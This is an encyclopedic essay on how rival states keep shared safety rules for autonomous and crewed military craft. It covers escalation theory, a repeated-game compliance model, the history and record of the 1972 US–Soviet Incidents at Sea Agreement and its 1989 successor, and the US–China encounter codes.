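# Mutual safety constraints between rival autonomous systems

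## Why rivals accept shared safety limits, and what autonomy changes

Mutual safety constraints are limits that rivals place on their own conduct, each on the understanding that the other does the same, so that a collision or a misread manoeuvre does not grow into a conflict neither wanted. Navies, air forces, satellite operators and stock exchanges all keep such limits. The military ones mostly assume a person at the controls, and that assumption is weakening. Armed forces now use large numbers of uncrewed systems, which are vehicles with nobody aboard, steered by a remote operator or by their own software. Some of these are autonomous systems, which select some of their own actions after launch without a person approving each one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the continuous link to a human operator as the critical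 weakness of today's uncrewed vehicles. If an enemy can jam that link, the owner has a good reason to do without it.

Suppose two rival states each keep an uncrewed patrol boat in a stretch of sea that both claim. The boats approach each other at right angles. Officers on each side have instructed their boat's software to hold course, because they thought turning away would look like giving up the claim. Neither boat has a working link to shore. They collide, or one classifies the other's approach as an attack and fires. The two governments have a wreck, a few seconds of video and no witness, and each has to guess whether the other meant it to happen.

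A milder case occurred off California in July 2025, during a US Navy trial. One drone boat stopped unexpectedly, and while operators were trying to diagnose a software fault, a second boat hit it at high speed, rode over its foredeck and kept going. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described this as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels. Both boats were in the same navy's trial, so nobody had to work out whether the collision was deliberate.

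### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation is therefore partly a matter of perception, so a scrape between two boats counts if one of the governments considers it significant.

The same study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation, each with its own remedy. In deliberate escalation, a party raises the stakes to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal, and the remedy is deterrence. In inadvertent escalation, a party acts deliberately but does not foresee that the act will escalate the conflict. This is less likely if each side makes clear beforehand which acts it would treat as serious. In accidental escalation, a conflict grows because of an incident that no leader ordered,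 such as a bomb hitting the wrong target or a patrol straying over a border. Training, clear rules of engagement and firm command make this less likely but do not rule it out.

In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adjunct senior fellow Thomas Shugart gives a historical example of each kind of unintended escalation. His example of accidental escalation is the Gulf of Tonkin incident, in which bad weather and false radar returns led Americans to believe in a torpedo-boat attack that apparently never happened. His example of inadvertent escalation is Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which Germany did not expect Britain to treat as a cause for war. Tonkin is an imperfect example because, as Shugart adds, the US defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to push for a wider war.

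Autonomous systems fit these categories awkwardly. Suppose a drone fires in a situation its programmers never considered. It has not malfunctioned, but no leader ordered the shot, so any escalation that follows is accidental. If a leader sends the drone on what he considers a routine patrol and the rival treats its arrival as an invasion, the escalation is inadvertent. In both cases, the rival can see what the drone does but not what the leader intended.

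Wars seem to rarely begin by either unintended route. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, points out that few conflicts have broken out without leaders' authorisation, and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high, as US officials did in 1962 after Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. Shugart agrees about the record but thinks an unintended war is more likely between the United States and China. The two countries would probably disagree about whose water an incident happened in, they have lacked dependable military communication links, and both have strong reasons to strike first once they expect a fight.

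### Limits on behaviour and limits on weapons

Arms control covers agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. Confidence-building measures are more modest steps that lower the risk of unwanted conflict without limiting the size of forces. They include notifications and other exchanges of information, communication lines, visits by observers or inspectors, restraints on how forces operate, and agreed rules of behaviour, such as "rules of the road" for how craft act when they meet. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a leaders' hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and added a naval agreement on incidents at sea (INCSEA) in 1972.

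Shared safety limits appeal to rivals because each side can keep its advantage. A navy can promise to signal before it turns and still build faster boats than its rival. Shugart also argues that a ban on autonomous weapons at sea and in the air is unlikely to succeed, because autonomy is mostly software and an autonomous drone looks much like a remotely piloted one.

These measures do little against a state that wants a confrontation. India and China had several agreements on conduct along their disputed border, but their troops fought deadly clashes there in 2020. Even so, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre judge in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that the agreements probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally avoided firearms.

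### Coordination and cheating

Two boats meeting head-on can pass safely on either side, as long as both choose the same one. This is a coordination problem. Once a rule sets the side, a captain who breaks it endangers their own boat. Such a rule is self-enforcing because each party is better off keeping it as long as the other does, so no outside enforcer is needed. Horowitz and Scharre compare this kind of rule to announcing that one will drive on the right and suggesting that everybody else do the same.

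Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls a rule "self-enforcing" only if breaking it immediately harms the violator through the breach itself. The economist Lester Telser used the word more loosely, to include arrangements that hold because cheating may bring losses later, when others respond. The ban on refusing to take prisoners is closer to Telser's sense, because an army that breaks it gives the enemy a reason to fight to the death.

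The two patrol boats in disputed water have a harder problem than choosing a side. Both owners want to avoid a crash, but each would rather the other boat turned. Game theorists call this Chicken. It has two stable outcomes, in each of which one boat gives way. Stein notes that the parties can also agree that both will give way, which is the second-best result for each. That agreement does not enforce itself, because an owner who is sure that the other boat will turn does better by holding course. A rule based on the boats' relative positions avoids some of this problem. The international collision regulations require a power-driven vessel to keep clear if it has the other on its starboard side, so over many encounters each side gives way about as often as the other, and a boat can turn without conceding anything about who owns the sea.

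In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Suppose the rivals agree that no armed drone will fire until a person has confirmed the target. Either could secretly remove that step to gain a faster drone than its rival's. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised this worry when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Testing presents the same difficulty, since a military that fears falling behind has a reason to field software before it is ready.

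Shared limits can fail when the gain from cheating grows, as an older example shows. Prize law, which governed how warships could treat merchant ships, worked tolerably for surface vessels, but a submarine that surfaced to comply exposed itself to attack. In the First World War the incentive to break the rules was too strong, the rules did not adapt, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

### When compliance pays

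Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they expect to meet again. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each side leaves the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own otherwise. This cooperation depends on what political scientists call the shadow of the future, which is how much later rounds matter to a decision made now.

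In each round, a state gets T if it cheats alone, R if both states comply, and P if both cheat, where T > R > P. Each state gives the next round a weight of δ relative to the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1. If one state cheats, the other catches it with probability q in any one round. After that, both cheat for ever.

A state that always complies receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Suppose it cheats once and then returns to compliance. It gains T−R immediately. With probability q the other side notices, and from the next round onwards the cheat receives P instead of R. That loss, valued today, is δ(R−P)/(1−δ). Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

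qδ(R−P)/(1−δ) ≥ T−R

Dividing both sides by R−P gives the usual form:

δq/(1−δ) ≥ (T−R)/(R−P)

A plan to cheat in every round until caught leads to the same condition.

If T=5, R=3 and P=1, the right-hand side is 2/2, or 1. At δ=0.9 the left-hand side is 9q, so a detection chance of about 11% is enough. At δ=0.6, as in a crisis when leaders doubt there will be a next round worth having, the left-hand side is 1.5q, and the detection chance must reach 67%. At δ=0.5 detection must be certain, and at lower values of δ the bargain fails even with certain detection.

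The numbers are only illustrative, but a fall in δ during a crisis is plausible. Shugart observes that in missile-age naval combat, a smaller fleet that fires the first surprise salvo may become the larger one within minutes. A commander who believes this has little reason to care about next year's patrols. Stein doubted that the repeated game fits world politics well, because states can disappear and the stakes of a single round are often too high to risk being exploited.

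The calculations so far leave out false accusations. Let f be the chance per round that a compliant state appears to cheat, perhaps because a sensor fault made its drone drift over a line. If every alarm ends cooperation, a 5% false-alarm rate ends it after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a compliant state may be punished anyway. With the payoffs above, each percentage point of false alarms raises the detection chance needed for compliance by two points, so at f=5% the thresholds rise from 11% to 21% and from 67% to 77%.

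This is a reason to have a forum where the parties can explain themselves before anyone retaliates. Horowitz and Scharre suggest direct military-to-military talks in which one side can ask about an autonomous vehicle's behaviour and the other can say what to expect of it, in private and with less pressure to save face. But a cheat can use the same forum. If officials accept every excuse, q falls along with f, so the forum is useful to the extent that honest parties can produce evidence that cheats would find hard to fake, such as logs or a repaired fault.

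Real agreements usually involve problems of both coordination and enforcement. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the single problem of cooperation, and Fearon argues that states nearly always have to bargain over which rule to adopt before they can enforce it. He thinks few rules are as fully self-enforcing as air traffic guidelines. In his model, when states expect to deal with each other for longer, a bargain is easier to enforce, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will live with them for longer.

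### What changes when software makes the decision

Speed is the most familiar concern. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that faster weapons let a force cross thresholds faster, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that shorter decision times may undermine hotlines, which work only if there is time to call. This matters even if no machine is designed to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how escalation could result from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information. A small mistake that two captains would have sorted out by radio could lead to several exchanges of fire before anyone ashore knows of the first.

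Programming is also invisible from outside. For missiles, verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement) could rest partly on counting objects. A rival cannot see whether a drone's code requires human confirmation before it fires. It can see whether the drone shows its lights, keeps its distance and turns when it should, which is why Horowitz and Scharre favour rules about outward behaviour. In the model, q may be high for a rule about passing distance and close to zero for a rule about code. But even after years of watching a drone pass safely, a rival knows little about what it will do when somebody shoots at it.

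Autonomy also removes the human commander from the scene. A human captain can work with an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard an order that no longer makes sense. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance of this kind. That is no longer true in general, since language models now act on loosely worded instructions every day. They also argued, in a point that has held up better, that commanders cannot foresee every situation, so sending an autonomous system into a crisis commits them in advance to actions they might not choose at the time. A more flexible machine eases this problem but may be harder for the rival to predict.

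A commander may not be able to call the machine back, either. If the communications link is down, a drone can keep fighting after its government has agreed to a ceasefire. Human soldiers have also done this, as at the Battle of New Orleans, which was fought after the peace treaty was signed because the news travelled slowly.

All of this makes it harder to know whether an act was intended. Governments have always had some doubt about whether a rival's officer was following orders, but with an autonomous system, even the owner may be unsure whether the act was intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trust between states suffers badly when the owner of a failed system can neither explain the failure convincingly nor promise that it won't recur. This makes the forum for explanations less useful just as false alarms become more likely.

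Losing a drone leaves no dead crew or prisoners, so it may create less pressure to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found, in a small set of crisis games, that teams that lost a drone chose milder responses than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. His later book, *The Remote Revolution*, reports the same general pattern. But he told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), that cheaper operations also tempt leaders into more confrontations, and that the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question.

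Autonomy may make each incident calmer but the rules harder to sustain. If a breakdown of the rules means losing machines instead of people, mutual cheating is less painful, so P rises in the compliance condition. In the example, raising P from 1 to 2 doubles the detection chance needed at δ=0.9 to 22%, and at δ=0.6 even certain detection is not enough.

### Whether machines would keep the rules better

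Autonomy could plausibly make encounters between rivals safer. Human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea, and Shugart notes that autonomous navigation may reduce it and that uncrewed systems may make less emotional decisions in combat. People also cause accidents involving drones. In June 2025, a month before the collision off California, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized its support boat. The Maritime Executive reported that somebody had sent a command by mistake.

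For coordination problems this seems largely right. Software that always passes on the agreed side is free of fatigue and the urge to show off, and its regularity makes the other side's job easier. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the owner is the one tempted to break the rule. A government that wants to do so can program the breach, and the machine will carry it out as dependably as it would have complied. Obedience also does not help when instructions conflict, as when two boats both have orders to hold course.

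In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is mainly about nuclear forces, Horowitz argues that many of the alarming scenarios require militaries to act against their own interests, because they want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He expects the danger to change as a technology ages. Early on, people tend to overrate a new system and stop looking for its mistakes, which is known as automation bias. Later, they may trust it less than it deserves. He also says there is too little evidence yet to measure the effect on nuclear stability, so the claim that machines will keep to rules more reliably is still a forecast about how carefully their owners will test and use them.

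## The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships in the 1960s were already bound by the same collision regulations as merchant ships, but their captains often broke them on purpose. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, shone searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously while aircraft were taking off and landing. Soviet officers complained that American jets buzzed their ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had taken part as a destroyer captain in the Baltic and later headed the US Navy, called all this "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken", as quoted by the historian David Winkler in a talk printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). INCSEA was an attempt to end this harassment while letting both navies continue to watch each other.

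### How the talks came about

For the first fifteen years of the Cold War, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mostly in the air, as American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to collect intelligence. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites an estimate that more than 200 American airmen died. The Soviet navy stayed close to its coast until the mid-1960s, when it began to deploy across the world's oceans and the dangerous encounters shifted to the sea.

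On 10 May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. Washington immediately protested to the Soviet embassy, but a different Soviet destroyer hit the Walker the next day. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, proposed that the United States consider letting its navy fire when challenged in this way. The Johnson administration instead offered talks in April 1968. Moscow ignored the offer, even though a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea the following month while making repeated passes near the carrier USS Essex. All its crew died, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012).

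Moscow accepted in November 1970, for reasons not fully known outside the Soviet government. A Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal the evening before, but Winkler doubts that a bureaucracy could react that fast. He finds other motives more plausible. A Soviet captain told an American delegate that the navy had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties, some of whom might lack the maturity or ship-handling skill. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown large enough to be worth harassing. And the navy, which ranked low among the Soviet services, stood to gain prestige from dealing directly with the Americans. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably mattered most, though they admit that the evidence doesn't let them weigh the motives precisely.

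The navies ran the talks themselves in two short rounds, the first in Moscow in October 1971 and the second in Washington the following May. The main disagreement was over the Soviets' demand for fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, partly because their intelligence collection depended on getting close and partly because a fixed distance might set a precedent in the law of the sea negotiations then under way. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that they could raise the matter again. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

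### What the two navies promised

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the agreement's clauses. Ships near each other had to keep well clear and avoid hindering the other side's formations (groups of ships sailing in a set pattern). Neither navy could manoeuvre its formations through busy traffic lanes. A ship following another to watch it had to stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, but the text specifies no distance. Ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies cannot turn freely, so others had to leave them room.

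Other clauses covered behaviour that a captain could mistake for the start of an attack. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, from launching objects towards them and from lighting up their bridges. Pilots had to approach with "the greatest caution and prudence" and could not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

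The agreement also called for ships to signal their intentions with internationally recognised codes and to warn others when submarines were exercising nearby. Each side would normally broadcast three to five days' notice of any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft.

After a collision or other incident, the two navies were to exchange information through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow, so the first exchange bypassed the foreign ministries. Delegations were to meet every year to review how the agreement was working. The agreement provided for no outside inspectors or set penalties, and it did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail on the high seas.

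The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation to forget about gathering intelligence and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, an airline had left the Soviet delegation's luggage behind, and Weinel, for reasons he could never explain, falsely told his counterpart that the Americans were still searching it. The Soviet admiral took this for candour and praised Weinel's honesty around Washington. The review led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

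### Whether incidents fell

The most specific figure comes from Pedrozo, who writes that incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement took effect. He took the figure from an article by a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon, and does not say what counted as an incident. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, Navy secretary under President Reagan, as saying in 1985, without giving a number, that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

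Winkler's book contains the fullest list of cases, but it does not allow a simple before-and-after comparison. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of the 2017 edition, reports some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 "reportable incidents" from then until 2016. That is a modest decline, from about nine a year before the agreement to seven a year after it. But the later total includes encounters with China's navy, and the two labels may not cover the same kinds of event. Pedrozo's figure of 100 incidents a year would reach 250 in two and a half years, so his count and the earlier total must include different things.

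No consistent yearly count of incidents seems to exist. INCSEA never defined an incident. It called for information on collisions, incidents that caused damage and "other incidents at sea", so a year with one collision and fifty low passes could count as one incident or fifty-one. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) adapts a definition from commercial shipping that leaves out casualties and deliberate acts meant to harm a ship's safety, so a count based on it could miss some of the worst cases.

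A real fall in incidents still seems likely, because the people who dealt with the problem describe particular practices that ended. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". In *Incidents at Sea*, a more critical review of Winkler's book, McKinney (2019) accepts that incidents became rarer and less severe. The size of the fall is unknown.

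It is harder to show that the agreement caused the fall. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had dropped once before without an agreement, from late 1968 through 1969, partly in response to American complaints. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet exercise Okean put more than 200 ships to sea. A comparison that starts in 1970 or 1971 therefore starts from a bad period, and incidents might have fallen somewhat without the agreement.

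Détente, the general easing of relations in the early 1970s, may have helped reduce harassment at sea, but it seems unlikely to have been the only cause. The same Moscow summit produced the first agreements limiting strategic weapons. If détente alone had reduced the harassment, it should have returned to its earlier level after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Lehman's remarks suggest that it did not, and he had little reason to flatter the Soviets, since he was building up the American fleet to oppose them.

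The navies may also have met less often. The abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several "benign years" in the 1970s before changes in American policy and strategy brought the fleets into greater contact. If encounters also fell, say from 1,000 to 400, then a fall from 100 incidents to 40 would not show that behaviour had improved. Nobody appears to have published the number of encounters, which would be needed to settle the question.

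Changes in reporting could bias the figures in either direction. A formal complaints channel gives captains a reason to report close passes they would once have ignored, but two navies that value the arrangement may settle small matters without recording them. The young Soviet captains were also gaining experience over the same period, which would have made some accidents less likely regardless of the rules.

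### The agreement under strain

The first serious test came in October 1973, when Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides. Pedrozo reports that no serious incident occurred between them and partly credits INCSEA. This is useful evidence against the idea that incidents fell only because the fleets kept apart. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they fell because of détente, which had not yet broken down. Both navies also had an unusually strong reason to be careful that month.

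The spring of 1980 was a better test because relations were very poor by then. The US Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the Americans alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents on 20 and 26 April. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington.

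The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the chief of naval operations, considered postponing it, and a senior colleague asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that a delay might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review existed so that each side could seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had eight to discuss. The Pentagon did not approve the delay, and the delegation went to Moscow, where it declined the more lavish entertainment. This offended the Soviet officers, who repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

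Eight alleged incidents in sixteen days is a poor record for the rules themselves. When an American ship came to watch a sensitive exercise, Soviet crews seem to have harassed it much as they might have in 1967, before the agreement. The two sides did, however, keep meeting to discuss such incidents.

In 1983 the complaint procedure appears to have directly changed Soviet behaviour. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation, and the United States protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" and said they did. Another American admiral found them unusually open about their conduct at the next year's review. Both accounts are American.

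The Black Sea was always more troublesome. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves 1993) records that Soviet aircraft staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers there in August 1979, before the invasion of Afghanistan. In February 1984, Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of another American destroyer. The two governments disagreed about innocent passage, the right of a ship to cross another state's territorial sea if it does nothing threatening. The Soviet Union allowed foreign warships to do this only along approved routes, and it had approved none in the Black Sea. The United States regularly sent warships through waters where it thought a coastal state's claims were excessive, to show that it did not accept them.

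On 12 February 1988 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. A Soviet frigate, the Bezzavetny, radioed the Yorktown that "our ship is going to strike on yours". It came alongside at less than fifty feet and steered into the cruiser, damaging two missile canisters and losing an anchor. A smaller frigate scraped the Caron's side. A Soviet account describes American sailors on the upper deck smiling, waving and taking pictures. Both American ships held their course and left Soviet waters before noon. The Central Intelligence Agency judged that Soviet political leaders had almost certainly approved the action, perhaps because they expected a minor collision to look firm but measured.

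That morning, the Soviet crew announced what it would do and then did it. The Caron's report called the collision an INCSEA violation, but the agreement applied to the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about passage through waters closer to shore. Better signals would not have helped, because each side understood the other's position and rejected it.

The annual review played some part in what followed. At that summer's meeting, a Soviet admiral complained that the American operations were "unnecessarily provocative". McKinney reports that the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. Lawyers and diplomats then worked on the underlying dispute in separate talks. In September 1989, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two foreign ministers signed a statement that all warships have a right of innocent passage without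 notice or permission. The United States also assured the Soviet Union that it had no reason or intention to keep demonstrating the right in Soviet waters.

### Why the agreement lasted

Most American accounts attribute much of the agreement's success to its being run by naval officers. Winkler's dissertation concludes that the navy-to-navy channel changed behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had. In support of this view, a second collision came a day after a diplomatic protest in 1967, while a complaint under the agreement apparently stopped the harassment in 1983. The comparison is loose, though, because in 1967 neither diplomats nor naval officers had an agreement to appeal to. The Soviet navy also had its own motive for protecting the arrangement, since no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or corresponded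 with virtually every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources, so this account of Soviet motives is largely what American officers believed.

Privacy should make it easier for an officer to admit a mistake. Anthony and colleagues illustrate this with a case from June 2021, when Russian aircraft and warships confronted the British destroyer HMS Defender near Crimea. Britain and Russia had their own incidents-at-sea agreement and could have discussed the encounter confidentially, but journalists were on board and the story soon became public. It is doubtful that private talks would have achieved much, since the two governments disagreed about whose waters these were. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what was reported or how it was settled.

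The agreement drew on collision rules that both navies already knew, which presumably made it easier to negotiate and to teach. Admiral Gary Roughead, then chief of naval operations, said in 2011 that the rules of the road were enough for dealings with China without any special agreement. But those rules already applied when two Soviet ships hit the Walker. Redden and Saunders argue that the existing rules at sea were adequate and that dangerous encounters between the United States and China came from China's wish to make American surveillance riskier. Familiar rules help crews avoid a collision only if they want to avoid one. The United States and China later adopted their own rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

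Reciprocity probably explains more. By the early 1970s Soviet intelligence ships and long-range aircraft were operating off both American coasts, and American ones were operating around the Soviet Union, so each side could harass the other's. These conditions are close to those that favor cooperation in a repeated game. The ships would meet again, the gain from any one close pass was small, and a crew would almost certainly notice if it had nearly been rammed. Lehman also gave direct evidence of reciprocity when he said that the Soviets had complained about how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and that the US Navy had changed its procedures. Redden and Saunders find less of this symmetry between the United States and China, and less restraint, but the two relationships differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

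### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The collisions off Crimea also led to a second agreement. In July 1988 the two countries' most senior military officers announced a joint working group on avoiding dangerous activities. They signed the resulting agreement in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. It extended beyond the ships and aircraft at sea covered by INCSEA to armed forces on land, Soviet border troops and the US Coast Guard.

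The text, published as the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), covers four kinds of activity when the two sides' forces are close together in peacetime:

- entering the other side's territory by mistake or because of circumstances beyond the crew's control
- using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side in a "special caution area", a region that both have agreed to treat as sensitive
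- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could cause harm

The agreement lists radio frequencies and standard phrases for crews to use, and sets up a joint military commission that meets at least once a year. Either country can leave on six months' written notice.

The clause on command networks defines interference as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the signals and systems through which a side controls its forces. A crew that detects harmful interference, and believes the other side's nearby forces are causing it, may tell them so. If those forces find they are responsible, they must act quickly to stop it. A commander who has lost contact can therefore ask the other side about it before assuming an attack has begun.

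The procedure has other weaknesses. The crew does not have to report the problem, and only the forces under suspicion can establish that they caused it, so a force that is jamming on purpose can deny it. The clause covers equipment as well as people, so its wording should also protect the control link of an uncrewed boat or aircraft, but somebody has to notice the fault and report it.

The agreement would not have settled the dispute that led to it. One article leaves navigation rights unchanged, and an attached statement clarifies that this includes innocent passage by warships.

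### The two agreements since 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO and Russian forces met more often at sea and in the air. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017, another flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, at an altitude of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots. That November, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. Winkler, writing in 2016 after the Donald Cook incident, still regarded such episodes as rare, minor problems in the agreement's 44-year record.

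Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, Richard Moss of the US Naval War College noted that American commanders are obliged to defend themselves against demonstrated hostile intent, and asked when a fast pass at deck level becomes a demonstration of it. He suggested that it might be time to adopt the fixed distances that Moscow had wanted since 1971. Radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure, and ships no longer need to be so close to watch each other. A fixed distance would make violations easier to prove, but a bold pilot might also use it to judge how close he can fly without breaking the rule. In 2021, Britain and Russia adjusted the safe distances in their own agreement to account for modern weapons.

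The annual review has become irregular. Moss mentions breaks of several years, although the two sides met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 and in Moscow in May 2021. Anthony and colleagues still listed the 2021 meeting as the latest consultation in March 2023. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Pentagon officials considered postponing the 1980 review or moving it to a neutral city, but it went ahead in Moscow, partly because it was the place to complain about violations. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the meetings seem to have lapsed for at least a year, which is a serious loss if the review mattered as much as its participants believed.

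The rules remained in effect after the meetings stopped. Anthony and colleagues counted twelve NATO members with incidents-at-sea agreements with Russia in 2023. On INCSEA's fiftieth anniversary, three months into the war in Ukraine, Winkler argued that its negotiators had such a period in mind, when one crew's mistake could look like an act of war. Encounters continued, however, and in March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea.

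There is less public record of the 1989 agreement. Raynova still included it in her 2016 survey, alongside Moscow's similar agreements with Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic, but it is hard to find a recent case in which anyone used its procedure for interference. Such a procedure could have been useful in June 2021, when false tracking signals, reportedly Russian, showed HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate heading for the naval base at Sevastopol while both ships were in another port. The 1972 agreement has no rule about false position signals, and the 1989 clause would cover them only if they disrupted the systems that control a ship.

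## US–China rules for encounters at sea and in the air

The United States and China have their own version of most of INCSEA, the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Senior officers meet each year to discuss safety, a code sets out how warships should signal when they meet by chance, and separate rules cover pilots who intercept each other. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that these documents already contain the mechanisms that made INCSEA succeed. But the results have been weaker, as Chinese ships and aircraft have kept passing dangerously close to American ones, and Beijing has broken off the meetings when relations worsened.

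### What the four documents require

The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998. Its text, published as "The World and Japan" Database's *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), provides for talks between the two sides but does not govern how a ship or aircraft should manoeuvre. An admiral or general leads each delegation at an annual meeting of two or three days. Working groups study particular subjects, and the two sides can arrange a special meeting about a specific concern.

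Even the commitment to meet is loose. The parties promise to encourage consultations "as appropriate", and a party that cannot take part only has to notify the other in writing. It would therefore be hard to call a postponed meeting a breach. By contrast, a US legal adviser feared that the Soviets might call a postponement of the 1980 INCSEA review a breach of that agreement.

Twenty-one Pacific nations adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao, China, in April 2014, according to *Conduct for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES)* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2014). A Pentagon spokesman quoted in *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt* (Marshall, 2014) said that the code offers safety procedures, basic communications plans and manoeuvring instructions for "naval ships and naval aircraft". That description does not include coast guards or fishing fleets.

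Four months later, a Chinese fighter came within 50 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft about 135 miles east of the Chinese island of Hainan, and climbed in front of it to show the weapons under its wings. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident pushed Washington to seek results before a summit in Beijing that November. The result was a memorandum of understanding, the Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), which builds on CUES and the international collision regulations. It initially covered meetings between ships, and officials added an annex on aircraft in September 2015, as the Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015) records.

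Under the air annex, an intercepting pilot should keep a safe separation and the pilot of the intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Aircrews should also refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", a clause quoted in The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*. The annex encourages crews to talk to each other but explicitly does not require it.

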